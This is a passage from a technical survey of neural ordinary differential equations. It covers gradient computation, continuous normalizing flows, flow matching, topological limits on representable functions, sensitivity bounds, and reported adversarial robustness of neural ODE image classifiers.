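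*Checkpointing* reduces the memory that direct backpropagation needs. For a solve of 100 steps, the program can store the state at every tenth step and discard everything else. On the way back, it recomputes ten steps from the nearest stored state, backpropagates through them, and repeats this for the previous ten. This takes about one extra forward solve, but the program holds only about ten states and the internal values of ten steps, instead of the internal values of all 100. The recomputation runs forwards from a stored state, so errors do not grow as they do when the equation is solved backwards. Zhuang and colleagues developed a version for adaptive solvers and reported half the error rate in half the training time on image classification.

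Memory still grows with the number of evaluations in each step, which is six for the common Dormand–Prince method. *Symplectic Adjoint Method for Exact Gradient of Neural ODE with Minimal Memory* (2021) reduces this memory use by also placing checkpoints inside each step.

*Reversible solvers* use a step that a formula can undo exactly. McCallum and Foster (2024), in *Efficient, Accurate and Stable Gradients for Neural ODEs*, build one from any ordinary single-step solver. Write Ψ(h, x) for the change that the ordinary solver makes to x in a step of length h. The reversible solver carries two copies of the state, y and z, and updates them in turn:

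y(n+1) = λ y(n) + (1 − λ) z(n) + Ψ(h, z(n))

z(n+1) = z(n) − Ψ(−h, y(n+1))

Given y(n+1) and z(n+1), the second line gives z(n), and the first then gives y(n). The backward pass thus recovers the solver's states, up to rounding, while storing only two of them. The number λ couples the copies and is slightly below 1, usually between 0.99 and 0.999.

McCallum and Foster compared their reversible solver with checkpointing on learning an equation for the density of a white dwarf star. With RK4, the reversible method trained in 2.2 minutes and used the memory of two checkpoints. Checkpointing took 4.95 minutes with 44 checkpoints and 254 minutes with two. The final loss was the same. On measurements from a chaotic double pendulum, with an adaptive solver, the reversible method was at least 2.9 times faster than checkpointing and used a sixteenth of the memory.

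These were small problems with small networks, and the method can need much shorter steps on strongly damped equations. With Euler's method as the base, the numerical solution of dx/dt = −10x decays to zero only if the step is shorter than (1 − λ)/10, which is 0.001 for λ = 0.99, whereas ordinary Euler allows steps up to 0.2. In the pendulum experiment, though, the reversible solver did not need noticeably more steps.

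| Method | Memory | Gradient | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint, state recomputed backwards | Constant in the number of steps | Approximate, and can fail when the flow pulls trajectories together | A second solve, often with more evaluations than the first |
| Direct backpropagation | Grows with every evaluation | Exact for the computed model | No recomputation |
| Checkpointing | Grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps | Exact for the computed model | One or more extra forward solves |
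| Reversible solver | Two states | Exact for the computed model, up to rounding | Twice the work in the forward solve |

Most current advice favours differentiating through the solver's steps with checkpointing. Razzaq and colleagues recommend it for most practical settings, and Diffrax does it by default. The adjoint method remains useful when memory is very limited and the flow is easy to reverse.

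Spurio Mancini's library can compute the same kind of gradient faster when many small systems are solved at once. It records the steps that an adaptive solver accepts, then differentiates a plain repetition of them. Once the steps were recorded, this was 5.6 to 14.1 times faster than Diffrax's checkpointing on three types of graphics card, but the advantage disappeared on stiff systems at tight accuracy.

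### A loss on the final state leaves the path free

All these methods compute the gradient of whatever loss the modeller chose, so a better gradient does not constrain anything that the loss leaves out. The simplest loss, such as an image classifier's, depends only on the final state. Suppose a model of drug clearance has learned dx/dt = −x, and compare it with

dx/dt = −x − sin(πt) − π cos(πt)

The second equation has the solution x(t) = x(0)e^(−t) − sin(πt). At t = 1 the sine is zero, so the two models give the same output for every input, and any loss on x(1) is the same for both. Adding measurements at t = 2 and t = 3 to the loss would not help, because the sine is zero at every whole number. But when x(0) = 1, the second model gives x(0.5) ≈ −0.39, which is impossible for a concentration.

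Massaroli, Poli and colleagues (2020), in *Dissecting Neural ODEs*, add a second term, ∫ l(x(t), t) dt, to the loss to score the state along the whole trajectory. The adjoint equation then becomes da/dt = −aᵀ ∂f/∂x − ∂l/∂x, and the rest of the method is unchanged. They used such a loss to train a neural ODE to follow a periodic signal, and it kept following the signal beyond the time span used in training.

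This constrains the path much more, but only on average and only for the training inputs. Suppose l is the square of the amount by which a concentration falls below zero. A dip to −0.1 that lasts for 0.01 units of time adds at most 0.0001 to the loss, so removing it would barely lower the loss. Inputs outside the training set don't contribute to the loss.

### Continuous normalizing flows

A neural ODE can also transform a probability distribution. A *normalizing flow* is a generative model that uses a reversible transformation to turn simple random noise into samples that resemble the data. Training it requires the probability density of each output. If the transformation stretches a region, the density there falls in proportion, and the determinant of the Jacobian measures the stretching. Computing a determinant generally takes time proportional to the cube of the number of dimensions,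 so ordinary flows use layers restricted to make the determinant faster to compute.

Chen and colleagues showed that the calculation becomes simpler in continuous time. Over a short time ε, the Jacobian of the transformation is I + ε ∂f/∂x. In two dimensions, if the diagonal entries of ∂f/∂x are p and q, the determinant is 1 + ε(p + q) plus a term in ε², which vanishes in the limit. The same happens in any number of dimensions, so only the *trace* matters, the sum of the diagonal entries:

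d log p(x(t))/dt = −tr(∂f/∂x)

This model is a *continuous normalizing flow*. For dx/dt = −x in one dimension, the trace is −1, so the log density rises by 1 per unit of time. After T = 1, the distribution is 0.368 times as wide and its peak is e ≈ 2.72 times as high.

During training, the solver starts from a data point and runs backwards to the noise, adding up the trace on the way. This gives the log density of the data point, and training adjusts the weights to raise the average log density over the data, which is called *maximum likelihood*. Each training step therefore needs a full solve and a gradient through it. In the paper's experiments on two-dimensional toy data, continuous flows generally fitted better than ordinary ones, although the researchers trained the two with different optimisers.

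The trace formula gives the exact change in density only when the ODE is solved exactly. For dx/dt = −x, four Euler steps multiply every state by 0.316, which raises the density by a factor of 3.16, but the trace formula gives a factor of 2.72. The reported likelihood is then wrong for the samples the model produces.

If the noise is Gaussian and the vector field meets the Lipschitz condition everywhere, maximum likelihood training can make the probability of a region of impossible outcomes small, but not zero. The exact flow is then a reversible map of the whole space onto itself, so every region with any volume keeps some probability. To rule a region out, the modeller has to restrict the noise or the equation.

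### Flow matching

*Flow matching* trains a vector field without solving the equation during training. Yaron Lipman and co-authors, among them Ricky Chen, the first author of the 2018 paper, introduced it under this name in 2022. In its simplest form, one training step works as follows:

1. Draw a noise sample x₀, a data sample x₁ and a random time t between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the point on the straight line between them, x = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁. A point moving along this line at constant speed has velocity x₁ − x₀.
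3. Evaluate the network once, at x and t, and adjust its weights to reduce the squared difference between f(x, t, θ) and x₁ − x₀.

The training step evaluates the vector field once and uses ordinary backpropagation, so it needs neither an adjoint nor a stored trajectory. A solver is needed only after training, to generate samples, so the network cannot adapt to a particular solver's errors. A coarse solver will still generate inaccurate samples.

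Many of these lines pass through the same point at the same time in different directions. The squared error is smallest when the network outputs their average velocity at that point and time. Samples that start from the noise distribution and follow this average field reproduce the data distribution at time 1, although individual trajectories do not follow the lines.

Suppose noise and data both follow the standard normal distribution, and training pairs them at random. The average velocity at x is then x(2t − 1)/((1 − t)² + t²). A trajectory that starts at 2 shrinks to 1.41 at t = 0.5 and returns to 2 at t = 1. During training, the noise sample 2 was paired with points from all over the data distribution, but the trained model always sends it to 2.

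So flow matching controls the distribution of the outputs, while the averaging determines where each input ends up. The loss is also an average, over random points on random lines, so a network can have a low loss and still be badly wrong in a region that few lines cross. If a trajectory drifts into such a region when the solver generates samples, it follows a vector field that training hardly corrected.

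## Which functions a neural ODE can and cannot represent

Training can produce a huge range of vector fields, but if the field meets the Lipschitz condition, trajectories that start at different points never meet. This prevents a neural ODE from representing some functions, whatever its weights are. It also provides a guarantee that covers every input, including untested ones.

### Why trajectories cannot cross

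Suppose two trajectories start at different points and are both at the point z at time s. The equation run backwards from z has the same Lipschitz constant, so by Picard's theorem it has exactly one solution. Both trajectories solve this backward equation, so they must have the same starting point at time 0, which contradicts the assumption that they start at different points.

This means two different trajectories can't be in the same place at the same time. If the vector field depends on t, a trajectory can still pass through a point that another one passed through at an earlier time, and leave it in a different direction.

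Different inputs therefore always give different final hidden states. Every point is also the final state of some input, which can be found by solving the equation backward. The exact flow is continuous, because two inputs a distance d apart end at most e^(LT) · d apart, where L is the Lipschitz constant. The same bound holds backward, so the inverse is continuous too. The flow is therefore a *homeomorphism*, a map that is one-to-one, onto and continuous in both directions. It can stretch, squeeze and bend space, but it cannot tear a region apart, merge two points or open a hole. *Augmented Neural ODEs* (Dupont, Doucet and Teh, 2019) examines what this means for machine learning.

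### Reversing a line

A flow on a line cannot produce even the simple function x → −x. Suppose some flow takes −1 to 1 and 1 to −1. The second trajectory minus the first starts at 2, ends at −2 and changes continuously, so it is zero at some moment. The trajectories meet at that moment, which is impossible for an exact flow. A coarse Euler step, however, can jump over the crossing. When Dupont and colleagues trained a one-dimensional neural ODE on this task, it sent every input to roughly zero, which is the best it can do under squared error.

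The same argument shows that every flow on a line preserves order, so the output always increases with the input. Conversely, Kuehn and Kuntz (2026) prove in *Embedding Capabilities of Neural ODEs* that a flow can produce any function whose slope is continuous and positive everywhere. Their construction moves each input to its target at its own constant velocity. For x → 2x over T = 1, an input a is at x = (1 + t)a at time t and moves at velocity a, so the vector field is dx/dt = x/(1 + t).

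In more than one dimension, a flow cannot produce a mirror image. By the trace formula used in continuous normalizing flows, the determinant of the flow's Jacobian is the exponential of ∫ tr(∂f/∂x) dt, which is always positive. A mirror image has a negative determinant. In the plane, x → −x is a half-turn with determinant 1, and a flow can represent it. In three dimensions, x → −x has determinant −1, so a flow cannot represent it, as in one dimension.

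An ordinary linear layer after the flow removes this obstacle. The vector field can be zero everywhere, so the flow leaves its input unchanged, and the layer can then multiply that input by −1.

### A disc inside a ring

Linear layers do not help when one class surrounds another. In the example that Dupont and colleagues use, points within a distance r₁ of the centre belong to one class, and points at distances between r₂ and r₃ belong to the other, with r₁ < r₂ < r₃. After the flow, a linear layer has to separate the classes, which means that a straight line must run between them. The proof that no flow makes this possible goes as follows:

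1. Take the whole disc of radius r₂. It contains the inner class, and its edge belongs to the ring. A homeomorphism carries the edge of the disc to the edge of its image, and the inside to the inside.
2. For the classifier to be right, the entire edge of the image must lie on one side of some straight line.
3. Draw a line through any point inside the image. The image is bounded, so the line leaves it in both directions, and the point lies between two points of the edge.
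4. If two points are on the same side of a straight line, so is everything between them. The inner class is therefore on the same side as the ring.

Kuehn and Kuntz extend the result to models with linear layers before and after the flow, and to inner and outer classes of any shape, as long as the hidden state has no more coordinates than the input. A more complicated final network could separate the classes, but the separation would then come from that network rather than from the flow.

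The obstruction also appears in the gradient of the model's score with respect to its input. A score that is high in the disc and low all around it must have a peak, where this gradient is zero. In a neural ODE of this type, the gradient is a product of the linear layers' weight matrices and the Jacobian of the flow, which is always invertible. If the weight matrices have full rank, as almost all matrices do, the gradient is never zero, so the region that the model assigns to the inner class has to reach the edge of the data somewhere. Kuehn, Kuntz and Wöhrer (2026), in *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets*, call this the "tunnel effect", because the trained model assigns a narrow corridor through the ring to the inner class and misclassifies the points in it.

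### What happens in training

A training set samples the ring only at separate points, with gaps between them. Dupont and colleagues sampled 1,000 points from a disc of radius 0.5 and 2,000 from a ring between radii 1 and 1.5. They trained neural ODEs and ResNets on these points for 50 epochs and repeated each run 20 times. The neural ODE eventually fitted the points, but with more difficulty than the ResNet. It first pushed the disc against the ring and stretched the disc, then broke through between sample points, and the number of function evaluations rose sharply as it broke through. In a one-dimensional version, with a segment between two outer segments, the neural ODE could not fit the function, and its evaluations nearly doubled during training.

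To see what the model did between the sample points, the researchers removed slices of the data, such as all points within an angle of 36 degrees, and measured the loss there. The training loss was near zero, but the loss on the removed slices was much higher, presumably because the flow went through the gap.

Similar problems occurred with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. When a neural ODE overfitted it, the solver sometimes needed more than 1,000 evaluations, and in some runs it needed steps too short for the computer to represent. A rising number of evaluations can therefore be a sign that training is pushing the model toward a function that topology prevents it from representing.

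### Weights as controls

Ruiz-Balet and Zuazua (2021), in *Neural ODE control for classification, approximation and transport*, use control theory, the mathematics of steering a system, to determine what a flow can do with a finite set of points. They let the weights change over time and treat them as a control input. Every data point moves under the same weights at the same moment, so a single control input must steer them all to their different targets, which they call simultaneous control.

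A linear system cannot do it. If dx/dt = Ax + u(t), the signal u(t) pushes every point equally, so it has no effect on the difference between two trajectories. A nonlinear activation function gets round this. Take a network with one ReLU unit,

dx/dt = w · max(0, a·x + b)

where w and a are vectors and b is a number. Points where a·x + b is negative stand still and the rest move in the direction w. By switching w, a and b, a controller can move some points while the others wait.

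For example, put one point of the inner class at (0, 0) and four points of the outer class at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Four settings of the weights separate them:

| Time | Vector field | Point that moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | dx₂/dt = 4 · max(0, x₁ − 0.5) | (1, 0) to (1, 2) |
| 1 to 2 | dx₂/dt = 4 · max(0, −x₁ − 0.5) | (−1, 0) to (−1, 2) |
| 2 to 3 | dx₁/dt = 4 · max(0, −x₂ − 0.5) | (0, −1) to (2, −1) |
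| 3 to 4 | dx₂/dt = 8 · max(0, x₁ − 1.5) | (2, −1) to (2, 3) |

The other two points never move. At the end, the centre has height 0 and the outer points have heights of at least 1, so the line x₂ = 0.5 separates the classes.

Ruiz-Balet and Zuazua prove the general version, that in two or more dimensions a neural ODE whose weights switch finitely many times and stay constant in between can carry any finite set of distinct points to any distinct targets. The targets must be distinct because trajectories cannot meet. With enough switches, the flow can also approximate a general function as closely as desired in average squared error. This does not contradict the ring proof, because a small average error still allows a large error in a thin corridor. Ruiz-Balet and Zuazua obtain similar results for distributions of points, roughly when groups with different destinations do not overlap.

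These theorems do not cover generalisation. In the example, the point (−0.71, −0.71) also lies on the ring around the centre but was not one of the four. The second setting lifts it to a height of 0.12 and the others do not move it, so the model wrongly puts it in the inner class. By the ring proof, any weights that classify the four points correctly must misclassify another point on the ring.

The theorems also set no fixed limit on the size of the weights or the number of switches, which both depend on the accuracy required and on how complicated the target function is. Large weights mean a large Lipschitz constant and more computation for the solver. Each stretch between switches resembles a block of layers with its own weights, so a model with many switches amounts to a deep network. The theorems do not show that gradient descent would find these weights, either.

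### Adding coordinates

Dupont and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, which they call *augmentation*. They append p extra coordinates to the input, set them all to zero, and solve the equation in the larger space:

d/dt (x, a) = f((x, a), t), with x(0) = the input and a(0) = 0

With one extra coordinate, a flow can map x to −x by rotating the plane through 180 degrees. An input x is at (x cos πt, x sin πt) at time t and reaches (−x, 0) at t = 1. Halfway through, the inputs 1 and −1 both have first coordinate 0, but one is at (0, 1) and the other at (0, −1), so their trajectories do not meet in the plane.

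An extra coordinate a makes the disc and ring just as easy to separate. If x stays fixed and da/dt = x₁² + x₂², then a equals the squared distance from the centre at T = 1. In the experiment above, that is at most 0.25 for the disc and at least 1 for the ring, so a flat plane separates the classes. The rate is constant along each trajectory, so a single Euler step gives the exact answer. The flow is still a homeomorphism of the enlarged space, but the function from the original input to the output no longer has to be one.

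In the ring experiments, augmented models learned faster, and their evaluations hardly increased during training. On the missing slices their loss was close to zero. Dupont and colleagues also compared plain and augmented models with the same number of weights on image classification, including SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers:

| Data set | Weights in each model | Test accuracy, plain | Test accuracy, augmented |
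|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 84,000 | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR10 | about 172,000 | 53.7% | 60.6% |
| SVHN | about 172,000 | 81.0% | 83.5% |

On CIFAR10, a plain neural ODE needed about 100 function evaluations to reach the same loss as one augmented with extra coordinates, which needed about 50. More coordinates do not always help, since adding 100 channels to MNIST images made the results worse. Augmented models were also still slower than ResNets.

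Extra channels clearly help on images, but the experiments do not show that topology was the reason, because nobody checked whether the classes of photographs surround one another. Extra channels do explain why some earlier neural ODEs avoided the problem. The MNIST classifier of Chen and colleagues passed each image through ordinary convolutions that increased the number of channels before the flow began.

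### When a neural ODE can represent anything

Kuehn and Kuntz show how much augmentation is enough when the input has n coordinates, the output has q, and a linear layer comes before and after the flow. If the hidden state has at least n + q coordinates, then for any continuous function, some vector field reproduces it exactly. For a single output, such as a yes-or-no score, one coordinate beyond the input's n is enough.

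The proof generalises the ring example. The first n coordinates hold a copy of the input and stay constant. The last q start at zero and change at the constant rate Ψ(x)/T, where Ψ is the target function, so at time T they equal Ψ(x). The final layer outputs these last q coordinates.

This removes every topological obstacle, but it makes the vector field equal to the target function, so learning the field is as hard as learning the function. Kuehn and Kuntz note that the construction is no use when the target is unknown, and they add another in which the vector field is fixed in advance. For a one-dimensional input, this field turns copies of the input into its powers, x, x², x³ and so on, and training only has to find the weights of the final layer. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval, so this model can too, but it needs one coordinate for each power, and a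 complicated function may need many.

Without the linear layers, the output is the first n coordinates of the final state, and Kuehn and Kuntz require the extra coordinates to return to zero. Such a model cannot represent x → x² however many coordinates it has, because the inputs 1 and −1 would both have to end at (1, 0, …, 0), and different inputs cannot reach the same final state. Kuehn and Kuntz extend this to n dimensions by showing that if one component of the target has an ordinary peak, valley or saddle, some two inputs near it would have to end at the same state. They use the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, which states that any continuous map from a sphere to a flat space of the same dimension takes the same value at two opposite points.

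A neural ODE with 2n coordinates can approximate any smooth, reversible target, according to earlier work cited in *Equivariant Manifold Neural ODEs and Differential Invariants* (Andersdotter, Persson and Ohlsson, 2024). The paper proves a similar result for data on curved spaces such as the surface of a sphere, where the extra coordinates are a velocity at each point.

### Narrow residual networks

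Residual networks can take jumps, so it might seem that they escape all this. Kuehn and colleagues show that it depends on how large the jumps are. They write each layer as

x(k+1) = ε x(k) + δ f(x(k), θ(k))

and study networks whose layers are no wider than the input. What matters is the ratio δ/ε, which compares the learned part with the copied part. Suppose every f is smooth with Lipschitz constant at most K. If δ/ε is below 1/K, the gradient of the output with respect to the input is never zero, however many layers there are. The gradient could vanish only if some layer's correction exactly cancelled the copy in some direction, and the correction is too small for that. If the layers are Euler steps of length 1/N and K = 5, any network with more than five layers is subject to the restriction.

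If f always maps two points to outputs at least k times as far apart, the restriction also applies when the ratio δ/ε is above 1/k, because the network then behaves like an ordinary network without the copied part. Only networks between these limits can have a peak in the middle of the data.

The researchers trained a ResNet of width two on the ring problem. With standard starting weights the tunnel usually did not appear, but with starting weights closer to zero it did. So the architecture alone does not determine whether a narrow ResNet can isolate the inner class, because some weights make it behave like a neural ODE. The distance between the two models also matters, because a network close enough to a function without peaks or valleys must still have a decision boundary that runs to the edge of the data.

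### Changing the number of dimensions

Because the exact flow is a homeomorphism, it also preserves the number of dimensions. Many networks change this number. An autoencoder, for instance, compresses its input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. Åhag, Friedrich and colleagues (*PolyNODE*, 2026) build a continuous model that can do this, with a hidden state that has fewer coordinates in the middle of the computation than at either end.

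The extra coordinates must be exactly zero when they reach the bottleneck. Under dy/dt = −y, a coordinate approaches zero but never arrives. The researchers instead use an equation of the form

dy/dt = −k · sign(y) · √|y|

which reaches zero after a time of 2√|y(0)|/k. With k = 25, the value in their experiments, a coordinate that starts at 1 takes 0.08 units of time. The square root breaks the Lipschitz condition at zero, so trajectories can merge there. The model can run forwards, but a merged state does not determine where it came from. To define derivatives where the number of dimensions changes, the researchers use a type of space called an M-polyfold, and they had to write their own backward pass for training.

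One experiment compressed a spiral in the plane onto a line. For a spiral with four turns, over 40% of the 5,000 sample points were out of order on the line at the start of training, and none were at the end. The loss included the known distances between points along the spiral, which made the task considerably easier. Another model reconstructed a sphere with a relative error of 0.06% using only the reconstruction loss.

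They then used the compressed spiral to classify points by angle. Because the labels alternate along the line, this step needed an augmented neural ODE, which reached 98% accuracy. Åhag and colleagues did not compare the model with ordinary autoencoders or test it on realistic data. They say that no general theory of differential equations on these spaces exists yet, and that it is an open question whether such models can learn anything useful that a flow in a larger ordinary space cannot.

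### A guarantee that holds for every input

The restriction that keeps a plain neural ODE from isolating a disc also makes its behavior more predictable. Suppose a one-dimensional neural ODE predicts the level of a drug in the blood from its starting level. If one patient starts with a higher level than another, the exact flow keeps that patient's level higher at every later time, whatever the weights. An ordinary network isn't guaranteed to preserve this order unless someone designs it to or proves that it does.

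In higher dimensions, the flow carries the boundary of a set of inputs to the boundary of the set of final states. Inputs inside the set end up inside the new boundary, so some verification methods track only the boundary.

The guarantee that distinct states stay distinct applies to the exact flow. It also holds for the flow computed with Euler's method if the step length h is below 1/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the vector field. Each step then changes the gap between two states by at most hL times the gap, which is too little to close it. Kuehn and colleagues found the same limit for residual networks.

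After augmentation, two trajectories still cannot meet in the larger space, but their drug levels can cross because the drug level is only one of that space's coordinates.

Trajectories in a plain one-dimensional neural ODE cannot cross, which is a limitation only if they cross in the real system. If two patients clear a drug at different speeds, the one who starts with the higher level may well end with the lower one, and the plain model cannot reproduce this. An augmented model can let the levels cross, but it still gives the same prediction for any two patients with the same starting level, because their extra coordinates both start at zero. To tell these patients apart, the model needs an input that differs between them, such as a measurement of kidney function.

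## How the output responds to a different starting input

The simplest counterfactual question about a neural ODE is what it would have predicted from a different starting value. For example, if a model predicted that a patient's drug level would fall from 1 to 0.368 in an hour, we might ask what it would have predicted from 1.1. Solving the equation again from 1.1 gives the answer. But when there are thousands of alternative inputs, or an attacker may be looking for the worst one, it helps to know, without trying them all, how much the output can change.

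### The sensitivity equation

The derivation of the adjoint used the fact that a small difference δ between a trajectory x(t) and a neighbouring one becomes (I + εJ)δ after a short time ε, where J is the Jacobian ∂f/∂x at the point x(t). Letting ε shrink to zero gives dδ/dt = Jδ. This equation is linear in δ, so the final difference is a matrix S(T) times the initial one, and S follows

dS/dt = J(x(t), t) S, with S(0) = I

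The matrix S(T) is the sensitivity ∂x(T)/∂x(0), and mathematicians call its equation the *variational equation*. For the drug model dx/dt = −x, J is −1 everywhere, so S(1) ≈ 0.368. Raising the starting level by 0.1 raises the prediction at time 1 by about 0.037.

Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) point out in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* that computing S(T) takes the whole trajectory, because J changes along the way. It can also take a lot of computation. S has one column for each input coordinate, so an image of 3,072 numbers needs 3,072 columns. The adjoint used in training avoids computing all of S(T). Because a(0)ᵀ = a(T)ᵀ S(T), one backward solve gives the effect of every input coordinate on a single output number, such as the score for one class. One forward solve for δ gives the effect of one particular change to the input on all the outputs.

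The computed model's sensitivity is the derivative of the solver's output with respect to the starting input. With Euler's method, it is a product of factors I + hJ, one per step. For the drug model with four steps, it is 0.316, while the exact solution's sensitivity is 0.368.

### Bounding the difference between two trajectories

Sensitivity describes very small changes. For two inputs any distance apart, the Lipschitz constant gives a bound. If x(t) and y(t) are the two trajectories, their difference changes at the rate f(x, t) − f(y, t), and the length of that vector is at most L‖x − y‖. The distance between the trajectories therefore grows no faster than the solution of dr/dt = Lr, which gives *Grönwall's inequality*:

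‖x(T) − y(T)‖ ≤ e^(LT) · ‖x(0) − y(0)‖

The bound describes the worst case, in which the vector field always pushes the trajectories apart as fast as L permits. For dx/dt = −5x over T = 1, L is 5, so the bound on the difference is e⁵, or about 148, times its original size. The difference actually shrinks to 0.0067 of its original size, so the bound is too large by a factor of about 22,000. For dx/dt = 5x, the bound is the same, but it is exact. The two bounds are equal because L measures how strongly the field depends on x, not whether the field pulls trajectories together or pushes them apart.

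A better bound uses only the part of the motion that changes the distance. Let m be a number, possibly negative, such that for all x and y

(x − y) · (f(x, t) − f(y, t)) ≤ m‖x − y‖²

The rate of change of ‖x − y‖² is twice the left-hand side, so the distance at time T is at most e^(mT) times the starting distance. For dx/dt = −5x, m is −5, and at T = 1 the bound equals the true ratio of the distances, 0.0067. For a smooth field, the smallest possible m at a point is the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2, called the *logarithmic norm* of J. For a bound over a region, the region must be convex and m must be the largest logarithmic norm anywhere in it. If that m is negative, the flow is a *contraction*, meaning that any two trajectories that stay in the region move steadily closer.

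In more than one dimension the result depends on how one measures distance. Take

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂

Both coordinates eventually decay to zero. But two inputs that differ by 0.1 in x₂ differ by 0.37 in x₁ at time 1, nearly four times the original difference. Here m is 4, which bounds the growth at a factor of 55, while Grönwall's bound is about 24,000. Measuring x₁ in units 20 times as large lowers m to −0.75, and the flow is a contraction in those units. Good units are much harder to find for a trained network than for two linear equations.

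A solver can amplify differences between starting inputs even when the exact flow contracts them. For dx/dt = −5x, two Euler steps of size 0.5 multiply any difference by (1 − 2.5)² = 2.25, while the exact flow multiplies it by e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.007 over the same interval.

*Ortho-ODE* (Purohit, 2023) uses Grönwall's inequality to argue for limiting the Lipschitz constant L during training, and reports better robustness on MNIST, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. A small L keeps differences between trajectories from growing much, but also from shrinking much, since the distance between two trajectories at time T is at least e^(−LT) times its starting value. Contraction everywhere is a problem for a classifier because it pulls all classes towards one another. *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* (Luo, Zou and Huang, 2025) makes this objection to models that force every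 trajectory towards one equilibrium, a point where the vector field is zero.

### Two inputs close together, two outputs far apart

A smooth vector field can send nearly identical inputs to very different outputs. Consider

dx/dt = x − x³

The rate is zero at −1, 0 and 1. Positive states move towards 1 and negative states towards −1, so the line has two *basins*, with 0 as the boundary between them. The solution is x(T) = x(0)e^T / √(1 + x(0)²(e^(2T) − 1)), and differentiating it gives the sensitivity. For T = 5:

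| Input x(0) | Output x(5) | Sensitivity at that input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.0004 |
| 0.01 | 0.829 | 25.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 148 |
| −0.01 | −0.829 | 25.9 |
| −0.5 | −0.9999 | 0.0004 |

Two inputs 0.02 apart lead to outputs 1.66 apart. The solution is smooth everywhere and the output changes continuously with the input, but it changes very fast near zero. Between −1 and 1, m is 1, so the one-sided bound allows a difference of 2.97. That is reasonably close to the actual difference, but too large to rule out a big change in the output.

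The table also shows that the local derivative can predict the output poorly for a distant input. At 0.5 the sensitivity is 0.0004, so linear extrapolation to −0.5 gives about 0.9995, but the true output is −0.9999. A model can be almost insensitive to small changes around one input and still give the opposite output for another. Even from 0.01, where the sensitivity is high, extrapolating to −0.01 gives 0.31, which has the wrong sign.

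Kuehn and Wöhrer measure this effect with the *finite-time Lyapunov exponent*, (1/T) ln ‖S(T)‖, the average rate at which the most sensitive direction grows. In the two-basin example it is 1 at the boundary, 0.65 for an input of 0.01 and −1.58 for an input of 0.5. They computed it across the plane for neural ODEs that classify two-dimensional points, such as two interlocking half-moons, and found ridges of high values along the boundary between the classes. Some ridge is unavoidable because the model has to separate the classes. If two inputs 0.02 apart end 1.66 apart, the sensitivity somewhere between them must be at least 83. Training can lower the ridge by spreading the separation over a wider gap, if the data contain one. Kuehn and Wöhrer do this by penalising exponents far from zero in the early part of the trajectory, which takes less computation than penalising the whole trajectory.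 They tested this only on two-dimensional data.

In general, each new input needs a new solve. In one dimension, though, trajectories keep their order, so the outputs for 0.4 and 0.6 bound the output for every input between them. Trajectories in higher dimensions have no such order, so the outputs for a few surrounding inputs do not bound the outputs for the inputs among them.

Solving from a new starting input gives the model's prediction, which may be wrong about the real system. Suppose the true field is x − x³ and every training example started from a positive value. Trajectories that start positive never become negative, so the data contain no information about the field for negative x. A model that learned x − x³ for positive x and x for negative x would fit the data just as well, but starting from −0.01 it would give −1.48 at t = 5 instead of the correct −0.83.

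### The claim that neural ODEs are naturally robust

Image classifiers are vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, images with small changes chosen to cause an error. Attackers usually find them with the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which for a neural ODE is the adjoint at time 0. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller moves and keeps the total change to each pixel within a set limit, such as 8/255 (eight of the 255 brightness levels). *Robust accuracy* is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly after the attack.

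Around 2019 several groups reported that neural ODEs resist such attacks better than ordinary networks, even without special training. Luo and colleagues trace one approach, tuning the solver's error tolerance as a defence, to Carrara and co-authors (2019). Yan, Du and colleagues (2019) made a broader comparison in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, using pairs of networks with about the same number of weights, identical except that one had a neural ODE where the other had residual blocks. They trained each model three times and scored it only on images it had classified correctly before the attack. The table gives their results for models trained on clean and noisy images. TisODE is their modified neural ODE, and ImgNet10 is a set of photographs in ten classes from ImageNet.

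| Data and size of PGD attack | Ordinary network | Neural ODE | TisODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | 32.9% | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.0% | 13.0% | 13.2% |
| SVHN, 5/255 | 14.0% | 27.2% | 28.2% |
| ImgNet10, 5/255 | 11.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |

The advantage is large on digits but almost disappears on the photographs. Yan and colleagues explain the advantage by noting that trajectories cannot cross. In one dimension, the trajectory of a slightly changed input stays between the trajectories on either side of it, which limits how far its output can move.

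This explanation is weak because the neighbouring trajectories may themselves separate. In the two-basin example, an input between −0.01 and 0.01 can produce an output anywhere between −0.83 and 0.83. In more than one dimension, a trajectory can also go around its neighbours. A simpler counterexample is a vector field that is zero everywhere, where no trajectories cross but every disturbance to the input reaches the output unchanged.

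The ODE network's gain could also come from applying its middle layers repeatedly. Yan and colleagues solved the equation with Euler steps of 0.1 over one unit of time, so the network applied those layers ten times, while the ordinary network applied each block once. A residual network that reuses its weights ten times would have been a useful control.

TisODE removes time from the vector field, so if the state that a trajectory reaches at time s is used as an input, its output is the original trajectory's state at T + s. Yan and colleagues add a penalty on movement between times T and 2T to keep these outputs close together. But the argument covers only disturbances along the trajectory itself. In the two-basin example, the trajectory from 0.01 moves by only 0.17 between times 5 and 10, but this does not bring the output for −0.01 any closer.

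### Adaptive solvers and hidden gradients

A model can withstand a gradient attack without being robust if its gradients are a poor guide to the inputs that cause errors. Researchers call this *gradient masking* or *obfuscated gradients*. An attack that does not depend on those gradients can still find these inputs.

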